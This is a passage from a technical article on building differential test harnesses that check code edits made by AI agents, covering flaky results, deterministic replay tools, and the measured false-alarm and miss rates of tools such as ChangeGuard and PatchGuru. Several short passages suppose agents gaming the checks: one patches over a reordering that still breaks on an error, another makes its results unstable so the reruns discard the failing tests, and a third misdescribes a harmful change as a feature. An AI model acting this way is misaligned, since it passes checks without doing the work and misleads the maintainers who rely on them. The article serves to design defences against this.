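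A caller can also corrupt a cache by modifying a result that the cache returned. In *Bug with memoization and mutable objects*, bolorsociedad (2018) reported a cached function that returned `[4, 5]`. After the caller set the first element to 0, the next call with the same argument returned `[0, 5]`. bolorsociedad suggested storing a deep copy. The Python developer rhettinger (2018) replied that this would defeat the purpose of the cache, and offered to add a warning to the documentation. Debian's *functools.rst*, a copy of the official text, now includes this warning against caching functions that have side effects or that must create a new mutable object on each call.

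Another trap described in the same documentation is that, by default, the cache usually treats equal arguments of different types as the same. Suppose `label(5, "EUR")` returns "5 EUR" and `label(5.0, "EUR")` returns "5.0 EUR". With a cache, the later call can return the earlier call's result.

A cache that returns the right results can still use too much memory. `functools.cache` has no size limit and keeps references to all arguments and results until someone clears it. The harness can call the function with many different arguments and compare the two processes' memory use.

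### Comparing sequences of calls

For code that keeps state between calls, the harness should use a sequence of calls as the input and compare what each call returns or raises. This tests the behaviour callers depend on, so it detects a stale cache without flagging a correct one. The same comparison works when the edit replaces a data structure. The harness restores the starting state before each sequence, but not between its calls. It doesn't need to log the code's calls to outside functions, which often change in a harmless rewrite.

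The most useful sequence makes the same call twice, with a call in between that could change the answer. If a module has six functions that read its state and four that change it, 24 of the 1,000 possible three-call sequences fit this pattern, not counting different arguments. Repeating a call is also useful after changing the object it returned, and after a call that failed partway through.

A sequence can still miss a difference that only an omitted call would reveal. The first Hadoop test would have passed any sequence drawn from the tests that existed at the time. If snapshots show that a private field differs, the harness can add calls that read that field. There is some evidence that recorded state catches faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Amplified Regression Test Oracles* (2023), generated tests detected more deliberately introduced changes when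 they also compared the state of objects.

Comparing state can also help filter out changes that probably don't affect behaviour. PyTation (Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, 2026) puts small faults into Python programs to check whether their tests detect them. It discards faults that leave both the execution trace and the state unchanged.

The harness should judge changes to plain data in arguments and to process-wide settings by comparing snapshots. A caller can read every element of a list it passed in, and the harness can't predict which one it will use next. A changed locale can also alter the output of code that no test sequence calls.

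### The reordered list in export_report

Change (e) needs a snapshot, because no sequence of calls to `export_report` reveals it. On the second call, the candidate receives a list that is already in order, but it writes the same report and returns the same count as the base version. The harm occurs in the caller's own code:

```python
rows = [{"id": 2, "amount": 5.0}, {"id": 1, "amount": 3.0}]
notes = ["refund pending", "paid"]
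export_report(rows, path)
for row, note in zip(rows, notes):
    print(row["id"], note)
```

This prints "refund pending" beside row 2 with the base version and beside row 1 with the candidate. The descriptions from step 2 list the rows in the order 2, 1 for both versions. After the call, the order is still 2, 1 for the base version but 1, 2 for the candidate. The maintainers' table requires an exact match, so the candidate fails. A comparison that ignored the order of elements would miss the change.

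An agent might respond by saving the original order and restoring it just before the function returns. That version passes on valid rows, but an amount of "n/a" raises an error before the restoring line runs, so the list stays reordered. The harness can catch this only with an input whose rows are out of order and include a text amount.

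## Separating real differences from unstable results

The comparisons so far assume that a version behaves the same way each time it receives the same input, but many programs don't.

### What varies in each channel

Meta (2022), in its account of a testing tool called Hermit, points out that a test's result depends on both the input the test supplies and implicit inputs: the order in which the operating system runs threads, random numbers, and replies from the network. One implicit input can affect several channels.

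| Channel | What can vary | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Return values | order of a list built from a set, sampled figures, fetched data | hash order, random numbers, network |
| Raised errors | a timeout or lost connection on some runs, an address in a message | shared machine, network, memory addresses |
| Output streams | times of day, order of lines from parallel workers | clock, thread scheduling |
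| System calls | order of calls, number of retries | thread scheduling, shared machine |
| Files and processes | modification times, temporary names, unfinished background work | clock, random numbers, thread scheduling |
| Arguments and globals | order in which workers filled a list, state of a random-number generator | thread scheduling, random numbers |

Hash order is easy to overlook. Python picks a new seed for hashing text each time it starts, so a set of names can come out in a different order on every run. Compilers can vary too. In *Reproducible Containers* (2020), Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues found that `gcc` reads random data to make unique symbol names. On a shared machine, other jobs can slow a run enough to change its behavior. In *Introducing Chaos Mode* (2014), O'Callahan noted that many tests set a timer and assume that certain events will happen before it fires,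 but whether they do depends on the network and the load.

The most common causes of flaky tests differ between languages. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) attributed 59% of the flakiness it found to test order, 28% to infrastructure, and most of the rest to networks and random numbers. Restoring the starting state before every run should remove most of the order-dependent flakiness, because those tests depend on state that another test changed. It would help less with the 53 repaired Rust tests in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), of which about 34% involved waiting for background work and another 25% involved other concurrency problems.

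### Comparing the base version with itself

In a self-comparison, the harness runs the base version many times on each input, and whatever varies between the runs is noise. The maintainers have three remedies, which they should try in this order:

1. Control the cause, for example by fixing a seed or replacing a remote service with a local copy.
2. Mask the part that varies, such as the time in a warning.
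3. Drop that channel for that input, and note in the results that nobody checked it.

They then repeat the self-comparison, which should report nothing.

Dropping a whole test because one channel varies discards its checks on the other channels. For example, if the warnings in `export_report` included the time of day, dropping every test with a warning would also remove those tests' checks on the report and the caller's list.

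Runs made one after another on the same machine can be too similar to reveal which results are unstable. Navarro Leija and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether software packages from the Linux distribution Debian build identically each time. They built every package twice and deliberately changed the time, time zone, language settings, directory and number of processors between builds. At first, none of the 15,761 packages came out identical, because the archives contained timestamps. After the researchers stripped the timestamps, the most obvious cause of variation, 24.1% were identical and the rest still differed.

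A self-comparison should therefore vary such conditions between runs. When the harness later tests a candidate, it should run both versions in each pair under the same conditions.

Repeated runs of the base version will still miss some unstable results. If a result differs from the usual one in 5% of runs, 20 runs will all agree about 36% of the time (0.95^20). *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites the Python study's finding that a typical number of reruns is not an effective way to detect flakiness.

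### How rare differences add up

Suppose a harness has 200 tests and compares five channels in each, which makes 1,000 comparisons. A spurious difference appears in 0.1% of comparisons, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A gate that fails a candidate for any difference would therefore reject an exact copy of the base version more often than not.

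The usual remedy is to run both versions again and count a difference only if it recurs. The chance that a given comparison produces a spurious difference both times is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over 1,000 comparisons, the chance of a false alarm falls to

1 − 0.999999^1000 ≈ 0.1%.

This works only if the second run is independent of the first. Let *q* be the chance that a spurious difference recurs on the rerun. The chance of a false alarm is then

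1 − (1 − 0.001*q*)^1000.

If the causes are independent, *q*, the chance that a false difference appears again on the rerun, is 0.001. If a remote service goes down for an hour and the rerun starts a minute later, *q* is close to 1 and the rerun removes almost no false alarms. At *q* = 0.5, the chance of a false alarm is 39%.

Reruns also help less when a few comparisons produce most of the noise. Suppose ten of the 1,000 comparisons each differ 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average rate is still 0.1%, and the chance of a false alarm on a single run is 65%. But each of the ten has a 1% chance of differing twice, so the chance of a false alarm after a rerun is almost 10%, about a hundred times higher than if all 1,000 comparisons differed independently 0.1% of the time. Self-comparison is the better remedy here, because 20 runs of the base version will probably identify most of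 the ten.

The harness can make the rerun more independent by waiting, using another machine, and swapping the order of the versions. If the base version always runs first, the candidate may always run with a warmer disk cache or on a busier machine. Running them in the order base, candidate, candidate, base spreads a steady drift in the machine's load evenly between the two. When hundreds of tests differ at once, a single cause such as a full disk is more likely than hundreds of separate ones, so someone should check the machine before the harness reruns the whole batch.

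### When only the candidate is unstable

Rerun rules can excuse a serious fault. Suppose an agent speeds up `export_report` by splitting 1,000 sorted rows into four blocks and formatting them in parallel:

```python
def format_block(block):
    return "".join(f"{r['id']},{r['amount']:.2f}\n" for r in block)

with multiprocessing.Pool(4) as pool:
    text = "".join(pool.imap_unordered(format_block, blocks))
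```

`imap_unordered` returns each block as soon as a worker finishes it. Usually the blocks finish in order and the report is correct. Suppose that in 10% of runs the second block finishes before the first, so the report lists row 251 before row 1. This is a race, because the result depends on which worker finishes first. `pool.imap` would have avoided it by returning the blocks in their original order.

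A rule that reruns each test once and discards it if either version's result changes, as DiffTestGen's does, handles this fault badly:

| Candidate's two runs | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| both correct | 81% | pass |
| one correct, one out of order | 18% | test discarded as flaky |
| both out of order | 1% | difference reported |

The rule is reasonable for a tool that looks for stable differences to show a developer. In a grading gate, it would reward an agent for making results unstable, because the score would exclude every test that caught the instability.

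The harness should instead decide what counts as noise from the base version alone, and then compare how much each version varies:

| Base version | Candidate | Treatment of a binding channel |
|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | compare the two results |
| steady | varies | fail, after enough runs to confirm it |
| varies | steady | pass if the base version could also have produced the result |
| varies | varies | pass if the base version could have produced every result, and errors are no more frequent |

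The base version's recorded results may not include everything it could have produced. If it wrote four blocks in whatever order they finished, there would be 24 valid orders, and 20 runs couldn't show them all. The rule should then require each block to appear exactly once, in any order. Frequency also matters because two versions can produce the same set of results at very different rates. If the base version loses its connection in 1% of runs and the candidate in 30%, users will notice the change, even though both versions sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

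### How many runs it takes

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, *n* independent runs will show it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the parallel version of `export_report`, where *p* = 0.1, 20 runs give 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Rarer faults need many more runs to reach the same probability.

| Fault appears in | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
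|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 88% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2% | 2,995 |

The runs can use different inputs. If five inputs each trigger the race 10% of the time, running each one four times is as likely to trigger it as running one of them 20 times.

A single odd result isn't enough to blame the candidate. Suppose each version runs 20 times, and only one run, from the candidate, goes wrong. If both versions had the same rare fault, a single bad run would come from the candidate half the time. The harness should therefore run each version another 100 times. Suppose ten of the candidate's new runs go wrong and none of the base version's do. If the fault rates were equal, all ten bad runs would come from the candidate less than once in 1,000 times.

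The calculation also assumes that the runs vary in the conditions that affect the result. *Concurrency testing using custom linux schedulers* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, describes code that uses data after another thread has made it invalid. The program usually doesn't crash until a busy machine or slow network adds a delay. Twenty runs on an idle machine may therefore reveal little more than one. Some of the runs should compete with other work for the processor and memory.

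### Fixing clocks and seeds

Noise is easiest to control when it comes from settings the harness can choose. The harness can set the random seed before each run and fix the order of Python's sets with the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`. It can also give both versions the same starting time by using a library that intercepts calls that read the clock.

Using one value for every test is risky, because a fixed seed can hide a mistake. Suppose a function removes duplicate names from a list, and an agent simplifies it:

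```python
names = list(dict.fromkeys(names))    # base: keeps the original order
names = list(set(names))              # candidate: order depends on the seed
```

When the input contains two different names, the candidate returns them in the right order for about half of all hash seeds. A harness that always used the same seed would have about an even chance of missing the fault on this input, however often it repeated the test. With ten different seeds, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. The harness should use the same seed for both versions in each pair of runs and change the seed between pairs.

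The same applies to time. A clock fixed at noon hides a fault that appears only at midnight or when daylight saving begins, and a program that waits for five seconds to pass may never finish. A better test lets the clock advance from several chosen starting times.

### Making a whole execution repeatable

Fixed seeds and clocks don't control the order in which threads run or the other details that the operating system supplies. Deterministic execution systems control these by sitting between the program and the operating system.

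Navarro Leija and colleagues built DetTrace, which runs a program and its child processes in a container so that the result depends only on the container's settings and starting files. It intercepts system calls, supplies random numbers from a seed, lists directories in name order and assigns predictable process IDs. It also decides the order of system calls from different processes and runs each process's threads one at a time. All 12,130 Debian packages that DetTrace could build came out identical when rebuilt, although 8,688 of them varied without it. DetTrace doesn't work for programs that use network sockets or whose threads wait by checking a value in a loop.

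Some of the same researchers later worked on Meta's Hermit, which can repeat an execution or vary it. One seed controls the random numbers and another controls the order in which threads run. Meta guarantees that a program that doesn't use an external network runs identically each time, down to its instructions and memory contents. More than 90% of the test programs Meta tried ran deterministically.

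*Reproducible Execution of POSIX Programs with DiOS* (Ročkai, Baranová and colleagues, 2019) describes a small model operating system that runs programs inside a virtual machine designed for software verification. The same program and inputs produce the same sequence of instructions, even with several threads, and a file that one execution creates is never visible to another. The verification tool can explore different thread orders and simulate failures such as running out of memory. Programs have to be compiled for DiOS, but `gzip` and several GNU commands needed no changes.

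A service that talks to a database on the same machine needs a wider boundary. brink.dev (2026) describes Bedrock, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) that makes a whole virtual machine deterministic. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, can't do this without changes to its code. Bedrock's developer wrote a new hypervisor but now thinks that adapting an existing one would have been smarter.

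Making each version's runs exactly repeatable doesn't guarantee that both versions receive the same implicit inputs. DetTrace's clock counts how many times a process has read it. If the base version reads the clock twice before writing a timestamp, and an agent removes the unnecessary first read, the candidate writes a different timestamp. This false alarm recurs on every rerun, so the harness still needs to mask the timestamp. Similarly, drawing an extra random number or making an extra system call can shift later values or thread switches.

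### Recording a failure with rr

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that records the results of system calls and the exact moments when execution switches between threads as a program runs. During replay, rr supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the calls, so the program goes through the same steps with the same values in memory.

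A harness can't record the base version and replay that recording with the candidate, because changing the code generally makes a recording invalid (*Literate Tracing*, 2025). But rr can preserve a rare failure. If the parallel version of `export_report` writes its rows out of order on one run in ten, a developer can record a failing run and replay it as often as necessary. Aten (2025), in *rr's chaos mode for hard to reproduce bugs*, recommends recording every run and quickly discarding the ones that pass.

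### What a single fixed schedule hides

If the harness used one fixed schedule, the parallel version's blocks might finish in the right order every time. Twenty runs would then provide no more evidence than one, and the 88% chance of finding the fault would no longer apply. The harness would miss a fault that makes the report wrong in 10% of production runs.

DetTrace's other fixed behaviours hide other faults. It sorts directory listings, so a candidate that stopped sorting file names to save time would still pass. The Python study describes a flaky test that depended on listing order in this way. DetTrace also repeats a partial read until it has all the requested data. A read from a pipe often returns only part of the data, so a candidate that stopped checking for this would work in DetTrace but lose data elsewhere.

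Running one thread at a time can still reveal a race if the switch between threads comes at the right moment, but not faults that depend on how processors share memory. On some processors, one core can see another core's writes in a different order from the program's. O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that rr can't observe the resulting bugs, so some runs should use several cores without any of these tools.

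Running a program under many thread schedules reveals much of the behaviour that a single schedule misses. In *Introducing rr Chaos Mode*, O'Callahan (2016) explains that he added a mode that randomises when threads run because intermittent test failures had often been hard to reproduce in rr. In *Deeper Into Chaos* (2016), he found that some bugs appear only if a thread waits for a long time, while others need a short delay at a precise moment, so the scheduler has to try both.

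Random schedules still miss some faults. O'Callahan (2019), in *Experimental Data On Reproducing Intermittent MongoDB Test Failures With rr Chaos Mode*, reports an experiment by Max Hirschhorn of MongoDB on 18 intermittent failures, with 1,000 runs in each configuration. Developers had already reproduced 13 of the failures by manually adding delays to the code, and rr reproduced nine of those and none of the other five.

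Hermit can also search for the cause of an unstable result. It runs a program under many schedules and picks a passing schedule and a failing one that are as similar as possible. It then tries schedules between them until it finds two neighbouring events whose order decides the result, and prints where in the code each occurred. Meta gives the example of a Python client that connects before a C++ server is ready. A conventional race detector wouldn't find this bug because it looks for unsafe memory access within one program.

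The tool by Kejstová and colleagues records a program's system calls and their results during one real run. It then replays those results while a model checker, which explores possible executions, tries other thread orders. This way, the program doesn't have to send the same network requests or change the same files again for each order.

The harness can run both versions under the same 20 schedule seeds. Once the versions make different system calls, the same seed no longer gives them matching schedules, so the harness should compare all the results from one version with all the results from the other, as it does for ordinary repeated runs. If the candidate writes the report out of order under seed 14, running it again with that seed will reproduce the fault.

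## Measuring false alarms and misses

A harness that reports nothing in a self-comparison can still reject harmless edits and miss harmful ones. To measure how often, its owner needs a set of edits that somebody has labelled without using the harness. Two figures then summarise the results:

precision = behaviour-changing edits reported / all edits reported

recall = behaviour-changing edits reported / all behaviour-changing edits

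Low precision means that many of the reports are false alarms. Low recall means many misses.

### How ChangeGuard runs a function in isolation

Gröninger and colleagues measured both false alarms and misses for ChangeGuard, which checks edits to single Python functions. ChangeGuard copies the old and new versions of the function into one small program and runs them there, so it doesn't need an installed copy of the project or a public function that leads to the edited one. The small program lacks the values the function would normally receive, so ChangeGuard generates them as the code runs.

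If the function reads `request.meta` and no `request` exists, Python would normally stop with an error. ChangeGuard intercepts the read and uses a small language model, trained on values recorded from real projects, to predict which of twelve kinds of value belongs there, such as an integer, string, list or object. The tool then picks a value of that kind at random. Its pool of strings includes those in the function, so a branch that begins `if mode == "new"` has a fair chance of running. When the model predicts an object, the tool supplies one that accepts most operations, from addition to indexing.

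Each version gets its own copy of every invented value. Calls to functions outside the copied code also return invented values. If such a call is in a `try` block, the tool sometimes raises an exception that the block catches, so that the error-handling code runs too.

After running both versions, the tool compares four things:

- the arguments and return values, converted to text
- standard output and standard error
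- the calls to outside functions, including their order and arguments
- the type and arguments of any exception that the code raised deliberately

An accidental exception may only mean that an invented value was unrealistic, so the tool draws no conclusion from that run. It tries up to 300 sets of values and stops at the first difference. If it finds no difference, it classifies the edit as probably preserving behaviour, unless no run reached the changed lines or every run crashed, in which case the result is inconclusive.

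### Results on 224 labelled edits

Gröninger and colleagues started with 299 edits, about half of which had commit messages containing words such as "refactor" or "optimize". After reading the code, they labelled 131 edits as changing behaviour and 93 as preserving it. They excluded the other 75 because they couldn't decide, so the results may not cover some of the hardest cases.

| Correct label | Method | Reported as changing | Reported as preserving | Inconclusive |
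|---|---|---|---|---|
| changing (131) | ChangeGuard | 91 | 12 | 28 |
| changing (131) | existing tests | 10 | 29 | 92 |
| preserving (93) | ChangeGuard | 27 | 48 | 18 |
| preserving (93) | existing tests | 2 | 18 | 73 |

ChangeGuard's precision was 91/118, or 77.1%, and its recall was 91/131, or 69.5%. The projects' own regression tests had a precision of 83.3%.

The 7.6% recall given earlier understates how many behaviour changes the tests can catch, because it counts edits without test results as misses. Gröninger and colleagues used stored test results where they could find them, and otherwise tried to build the old commits and run the tests themselves. They got no result for 92 of the 131 behaviour-changing edits, for example because the project no longer built. In the 39 cases with results, the tests caught ten edits, or 26%. A team with a working build would therefore do better than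 7.6%, but would still miss most of the changes. ChangeGuard's recall also counts inconclusive results as misses. Without them, it is 91/103, or 88%.

Of ChangeGuard's 27 false alarms, 21 came from edits that moved, removed or altered a call to an outside function. This is a serious weakness for checking speed-ups. Suppose a loop calls `get_rate("EUR")` 1,000 times and an agent moves the call out of the loop, so it runs once. The edit is harmless if `get_rate` only reads a number from a table, but it changes the bill if `get_rate` charges a fee for each request. ChangeGuard replaces the function with an invented value, so it can't distinguish these cases and reports both. A harness that runs the real function in a restored environment can compare what the calls did.

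In most of the 12 misses that ChangeGuard classed as preserving, the difference appeared only for particular values that the tool never tried. In most of the 28 inconclusive cases, it couldn't reach the changed lines, which tended to be in long, complicated functions. More runs would probably not help much, because the last 100 of the 300 permitted runs revealed only one further difference.

Precision also depends on the mix of edits. ChangeGuard reported 27 of the 93 harmless edits, a false-alarm rate of 29%. If a team tested 1,000 edits, of which 900 were harmless and 100 changed behaviour, ChangeGuard would report about 261 harmless edits and 69 behaviour-changing ones at the same rates. Its precision would fall from 77% to 21%. Reports of a harness's precision should also give the false-alarm rate among harmless edits, which others can apply to their own mix.

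### Refactorings by models from 2024

Gröninger and colleagues also ran ChangeGuard on refactorings by two OpenAI models from early 2024. They had asked each model to improve a function while preserving its behaviour. They then inspected 30 of the reported edits from each model.

| Model | Refactorings | Reported as changing | Confirmed by inspection | Estimated share that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
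| GPT-3.5 | 187 | 87 (47%) | 21 of 30 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 258 | 143 (55%) | 16 of 30 | 30% |

The last column multiplies the share reported by the share confirmed, so it leaves out any changes that ChangeGuard missed. After this correction, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 look about equally likely to break code, although ChangeGuard reported more of GPT-4's changes. Most of those extra reports were false alarms, again mainly from altered outside calls. Comparing two agents by raw counts of reported differences can therefore rank them wrongly if the harness handles one agent's code badly.

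In one confirmed case, GPT-3.5 rewrote a pandas function that checks whether a data type is categorical. For one family of types, the original compared the type's name with "category" and returned true or false. The new version returned true if they matched, but otherwise went on to a second check, which could give a different answer.

These rates are out of date. The FrontierRefactor results are newer, but they come from larger tasks and a different kind of check, so comparing the two doesn't show how much models have improved.

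For comparison, ChangeGuard flagged only 5 of 165 edits by RIdiom, a refactoring tool that follows fixed rules. One of those five was a real fault, in which RIdiom had accidentally deleted some lines.

### PatchDiff and the limits of labelling

People who label a set of edits need to know the correct behaviour. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, show how often that information is missing. They studied patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python projects. An agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes the test files the human developers modified when they fixed the same problem.

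Three agents produced a total of 877 passing patches. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests instead of only those in the modified files, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something.

They then built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the human one. It looks for functions that the existing tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It then prompts a language model with both patches to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. To remove flaky tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps a test only if every run passes with one patch and at least one run fails with the other. This rule can keep a test that exposes an intermittent fault in one patch.

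PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Kachroo and colleagues later got a similar figure, 28.4%, with their own tool. Running all the existing tests would have exposed only 45 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged.

One patch was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The human developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The agent skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let through points that really did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, and only the human version raised `ValueError`.

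That patch is clearly wrong, but most were harder to judge. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the problem report didn't specify the behaviour that differed. For instance, a user had reported that saving a figure in the plotting library matplotlib caused an error. The agent's patch and the human patch both fixed the error, but a reloaded figure still had its canvas (the object it is drawn on) only with the human patch, and the report didn't specify what should happen to the canvas.

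The share of differences found by PatchDiff that point to an incorrect patch is 29% if all 51 undecided patches are acceptable and 95% if all are wrong. Inspecting more patches wouldn't narrow this range much, because the required behaviour hasn't been decided. This is less of a problem for requests to make code faster, since the base version and the maintainers' table define most of the required behaviour.

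The researchers estimated that 11.0% of all the passing patches were incorrect, counting the undecided ones as correct. On that estimate, the agents' published success rates were 6.4 percentage points too high on average. (The paper's abstract gives 6.2, but 11.0% of the average success rate of 58.5% is 6.4.)

The agents also added behaviour more often than they omitted it. Of the 77 differences, 21 came from something extra in the agent's patch and 4 from something missing. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. This is a reason to test a harness with additions, such as the index file, as well as with deletions.

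### Judging differences against the author's intent

A tool that reports every difference as a fault is of little use for reviewing a bug fix or a new feature. *Testora* instead gives a language model the text accompanying a pull request and the differences its tests found, and the model classifies each difference as intended or unintended. In its own evaluation, the tool found 19 real problems.

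This method still needs the two versions to behave differently. If an edit was meant to change behavior but didn't, the model has no difference to classify.

Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, describe a tool that works out the expected behaviour before it compares anything. It collects the pull request's title, description and discussion, along with any linked problem reports. From these, a language model writes a program containing both versions of the changed function and a set of assertions about them. Some assertions require the versions to agree, some require a particular change, and others describe new behaviour. If the edit was supposed to make a function return one more than before, for example, the assertion is:

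```python
assert new_f(x) == old_f(x) + 1
```

If all the assertions pass, the model makes them more general and adds unusual inputs. If one fails, the model reviews the failure and classifies it as an error in the code or in the assertion. The tool treats the old version as correct, so an assertion that fails on that version counts as the model's mistake.

One pull request changed marshmallow's URL checker to accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/data.zip`. PatchGuru first generated an assertion for a lower-case address, which passed. It then tested `FILE:///etc/passwd`. The old and new versions both rejected this address, so a differential test would have found no difference. PatchGuru's assertion required the new version to accept it, and so exposed the incomplete fix.

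Le-Cong and colleagues tested PatchGuru on 400 merged pull requests from Keras, marshmallow, pandas and SciPy, each of which changed a single function. They ran Testora on the same pull requests with the same language model, GPT-5-mini.

| Tool | Warnings | Judged correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
| PatchGuru without the step that extends the assertions | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
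| PatchGuru without the review of failures | 195 | about 25 | about 0.13 |
| Testora | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |

Twelve of PatchGuru's 24 correct warnings were about previously unknown faults that were still in the code. The projects' maintainers confirmed all twelve and had fixed eleven by the time of the paper. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for precision are wide, at about 46% to 75% for PatchGuru and about 16% to 53% for Testora.

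The 24 also include seven cases in which the new behaviour was desirable but the pull request described it wrongly. A reviewer may find such a warning useful, but it would be wrong for a grading gate to reject the code because of it. If only faults in the code count as true positives, PatchGuru's precision is 17/39, or 44%.

The review step removed 156 warnings. Le-Cong and colleagues inspected 20 of these and found that 19 were false alarms. They conclude that leaving out the review would add only about one real bug, but if the sample is representative, about eight of the 156 warnings were real bugs. One real bug is too few for a reliable estimate, but the review may lower recall more than the table shows.

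Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, because the tool calls the changed function directly instead of through a public function. Three others came from incorrect assertions.

Nobody knows how many of the 400 pull requests contained bugs, so neither tool's recall is known. PatchGuru found 24 bugs and Testora found seven, including two that PatchGuru also found, which makes 29 distinct bugs. PatchGuru's recall is therefore at most 24/29, or 83%, and Testora's is at most 7/29, or 24%. The true figures are probably lower, because there may be bugs that both tools missed. PatchGuru also failed to produce a working set of assertions for 64 of the pull requests.

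*DIVE* combines the two approaches. It uses PatchGuru to turn the pull request's description into assertions, then searches for inputs that reach the changed code and make the two versions behave differently. It classifies each difference as intended or as a regression. Like PatchGuru, it handles single-function edits in the same four projects.

These tools are most useful when the task calls for a change in behavior. When the task is only to make the code faster, the maintainers should write the statement of intent, because an agent writing its own could describe the index file as a new feature.

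### How Heimdall's developers tested their checker

Published false-alarm and miss rates for one tool don't transfer to another, so a team has to measure its own harness. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for this. Heimdall translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. It then tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent, using symbolic execution and a solver. An error in the checker could cause it to certify a bad translation, so the developers tested the checker in several ways.

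They first compared each program in their collection with itself, and all 359 comparisons passed. They also prepared pairs of programs with deliberate differences, and the checker reported every pair.

Next, the developers used mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program to see whether a test detects them. Each altered program, or mutant, differed from the original in one field of its compiled code. Some of these changes have no effect, so the developers ran the mutants in a separate interpreter and kept the 119 whose behaviour had changed. The checker caught all 119.

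If a team uses its own harness instead of a separate interpreter to decide which seeded changes had an effect, it will discard exactly the changes the harness can't detect, and the harness will get a perfect score.

The developers also checked the part of Heimdall that interprets eBPF instructions. They tested 43 kinds of instruction on 200 random inputs each against the same interpreter, and ten whole programs on 200 network packets each against the Linux kernel. They found no errors in Heimdall and one in the interpreter.

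A further experiment tested the whole system, including the language model that writes the translations, on 16 programs with deliberate bugs and 18 correct ones. Heimdall found 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms. In all three misses, the translation reproduced the original program's visible behaviour, so the checker correctly found no difference. Dasu and colleagues could distinguish these misses from checker errors only because they had also tested the checker separately.

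### Seeding changes in every channel

The same approach works for a harness that records several channels. The team first runs unchanged pairs, all of which must pass. These are the easiest test for false alarms, because they reveal noise but not overly strict rules. For example, ChangeGuard's altered outside calls could cause false alarms only if the function had been edited. The team therefore also needs to test harmless edits, preferably ones like those agents make.

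For `export_report`, it could seed one harmful change and one harmless change in each channel:

| Channel | Harmful change, which must fail | Harmless change, which must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | count the skipped rows too | count the rows during the loop instead of at the end |
| Raised errors | raise `RuntimeError` for a text amount | reword the error message |
| Standard error | omit the warning for the last skipped row | reword the warnings but keep "row 17" |
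| System calls | rename the temporary file before writing the last line | merge the writes |
| Files | make the finished report readable by everyone | choose a different temporary name |
| Arguments | replace missing amounts in the caller's rows with 0 | sort a copy of the list in a different way |
| Global state | leave the process in another working directory | change the working directory and restore it |

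The verdicts follow the maintainers' table and the defaults for files and process settings. A different project might classify some of the harmless changes as harmful.

Each seeded harmful change should affect as few channels as possible, and the harness must report it in the right one. A change that makes the function crash immediately would show up in almost every channel, so it would be a weak test of any one of them. A short separate script can confirm that the change had an effect, for example, by reading the report's permissions directly.

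It helps to run each seeded change twice, first with an input chosen to trigger it, such as a report with two missing amounts for the omitted warning, and then with the harness's ordinary inputs. If the harness reports nothing on the first run, the fault is in the recording or the comparison rule. If it misses the change only on the second run, the team needs better inputs. Most of ChangeGuard's misses came from inadequate inputs, so a stricter comparison rule would not have prevented them.

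One seeded change per channel shows that the channel works at all, but says little about how often it misses a change. If a harness catches all *n* seeded changes, a 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. Heimdall's 119 catches put its checker's miss rate below about 2.5% for mutants of that kind. The same formula applies to false alarms. Its 359 self-comparisons put that rate below about 0.8% for identical programs, while the 18 correct programs only put the whole system's rate below about 15%. To show a miss rate below 10%, a team needs 29 seeded changes without a miss, and it needs them for each channel, because catching 29 wrong return values is no evidence that the harness would notice a changed file.

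Mutation tools can produce these numbers with little effort. Le-Cong and colleagues used Mutmut to alter the new versions of functions in their study. PatchGuru's assertions caught 70% of the mutants, the projects' own tests caught 58%, and the two together caught 81%. But such tools mostly change operators and constants. They rarely make changes that leave a background process running or remove a call to `fsync`, so someone has to write changes of that kind by hand.

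Le-Cong and colleagues acknowledge that catching mutants is also an imperfect guide to catching real faults. The team should add regressions from the project's own history, running the version before each faulty commit against the version after it. The Scrapy edit that ignored a retry limit of 0 would be a good one, because a harness catches it only if its inputs include that value. The team should hold back some of these cases when adjusting the harness. Otherwise, the final score will show only that the harness catches faults its developers had already seen.

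## What the harness costs to run

Catching rarer faults takes more tests, repeats and channels, which all add to the running time. In a gate that checks hundreds of candidates, that extra time recurs for each one.

### The cost of one candidate

The machine time for one candidate is

tests × time per test × versions × repeats × slow-down from recording.

The full cost also includes comparing the records, storing them, and paying people to review the differences.

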